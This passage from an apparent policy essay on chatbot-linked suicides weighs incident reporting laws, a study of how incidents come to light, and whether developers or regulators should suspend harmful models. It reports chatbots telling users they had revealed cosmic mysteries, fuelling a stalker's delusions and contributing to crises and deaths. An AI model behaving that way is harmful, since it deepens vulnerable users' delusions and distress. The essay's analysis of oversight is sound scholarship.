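OpenAI responded almost as firmly to a single computer security incident in 2026, which involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, until it had set stricter requirements. Pausing training doesn't affect people who use the current product, so it is easier to justify on limited evidence than withdrawing a chatbot. The pause also suggests that a developer can stop valuable work over one event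 when it takes the danger seriously.

### Which laws would require a report

A duty to report is a much weaker measure than suspending a permit, but it does ensure that someone outside the company hears about a death. Several laws now contain such a duty, though most were not written with suicide in mind:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What the company must report | Does one chatbot-linked suicide count? |
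|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Due in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay | Deaths and other serious incidents | Only if the chatbot is a high-risk system |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025 | Serious incidents | Probably |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, such as a catastrophe or an injury from loss of control | Probably not |
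| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026, with reports from July 2027 | A yearly count of referrals to crisis services | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Probably not |

The EU's causal standard is low enough to include a suicide. Under the rule for high-risk systems, a provider must report a death as soon as it suspects a causal link, even an indirect one. Draft guidance from the Commission gives the example of a doctor who harms a patient after relying on a faulty AI analysis, so a link can count even when it runs through a person's decision. The company that received the father's letter would find it hard to deny that it suspected a link.

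The obstacle is that "high-risk" covers uses such as medical devices and hiring but not usually a general-purpose chatbot. The separate duty for the most powerful models is more promising. Its accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, also covers deaths in which a model was only indirectly involved.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly address disasters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and the RAISE Act takes much the same approach. OpenAI's framework for complying with the EU and California rules uses similar figures, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. If a faulty chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in a year, each would probably count as a separate incident, and the company might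 never have to report any of them.

SB 243 is the only law in the table written for companion chatbots. It requires operators to have a published procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind known minors to take breaks. People injured by a violation can sue. But the yearly reports will count referrals to crisis services, not deaths among users. A rise in referrals could mean that more users were in distress or that the chatbot had become better at detecting distress.

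Reporting laws also depend on companies noticing harm. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 publicly known AI incidents from 2020 to 2026. The organisations' own monitoring had found only 24 of them, and journalists, users, researchers, regulators or courts had brought the other 456 to light. The paper found no evidence of a formal report in 83% of the cases where the EU's rule on serious incidents seemed relevant. These numbers overstate the problem, because incidents that a company finds and fixes quietly rarely enter a public database. The paper also relied on software that searched for keywords in published accounts, and many of the incidents happened before the EU's rules applied.

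### Who should decide

Unlike any outside body, a developer already has the conversation logs and can act within hours, as OpenAI did when it changed GPT-4o's system prompt. A regulator that first had to request the conversations, find experts and hold a hearing would have left HH in use for weeks.

OpenAI had the conversation logs, but in the spring of 2025 it was not yet searching them for signs of distress. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation. One of the first warnings came that March from users who emailed Altman to say that ChatGPT had revealed mysteries of the universe to them. Reporters at *The New York Times* later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died.

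A developer can also lose customers by being cautious. After OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson approves of the decision but thinks it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI was the one to make it, and he argues that competitors may be less careful. Lawsuits and bad publicity encourage caution, but they usually come after the harm.

Outside bodies also have weaknesses. The DMV had the power to stop Cruise, but it depended on Cruise for the video. Courts can order a company to hand over its logs, but the company may have retired the model by the time a court examines the evidence. The Raine case began in August 2025, and OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, the model involved. An official who is blamed for deaths but gets no credit for useful chatbots might also set the threshold for action too low.

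Courts can move quickly when someone asks for a narrow measure. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fuelled his delusions about her. Within about a week, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The judge did not have to decide whether ChatGPT had caused any harm. The order affected one user for a few weeks, whereas wrongly restoring his access could have put the woman in danger.

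It makes sense for the developer and an outside body to divide the decision in a similar way. The developer should take quick, reversible measures on its own judgement, because nobody else can act in time. It should report every death in which it has reason to suspect its product to the outside body, which should be able to ask why the developer did nothing or took only a mild measure. The outside body should also decide on heavier measures when users' safety conflicts with the developer's revenue. This could help the developer too, because a feature removed after a false alarm would be easier to restore if someone independent had declared it safe.

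This division works only if the outside body can see the evidence. The developer would have to keep everything investigators need for a replay, including retired models. Privacy is a serious objection to handing over logs in general, but a much weaker one when the family of someone who has died asks for an investigation. Mathias Habib's family went three months without information while the Lebanese police examined his devices, even though OpenAI had its own record of his conversations with ChatGPT the whole time.
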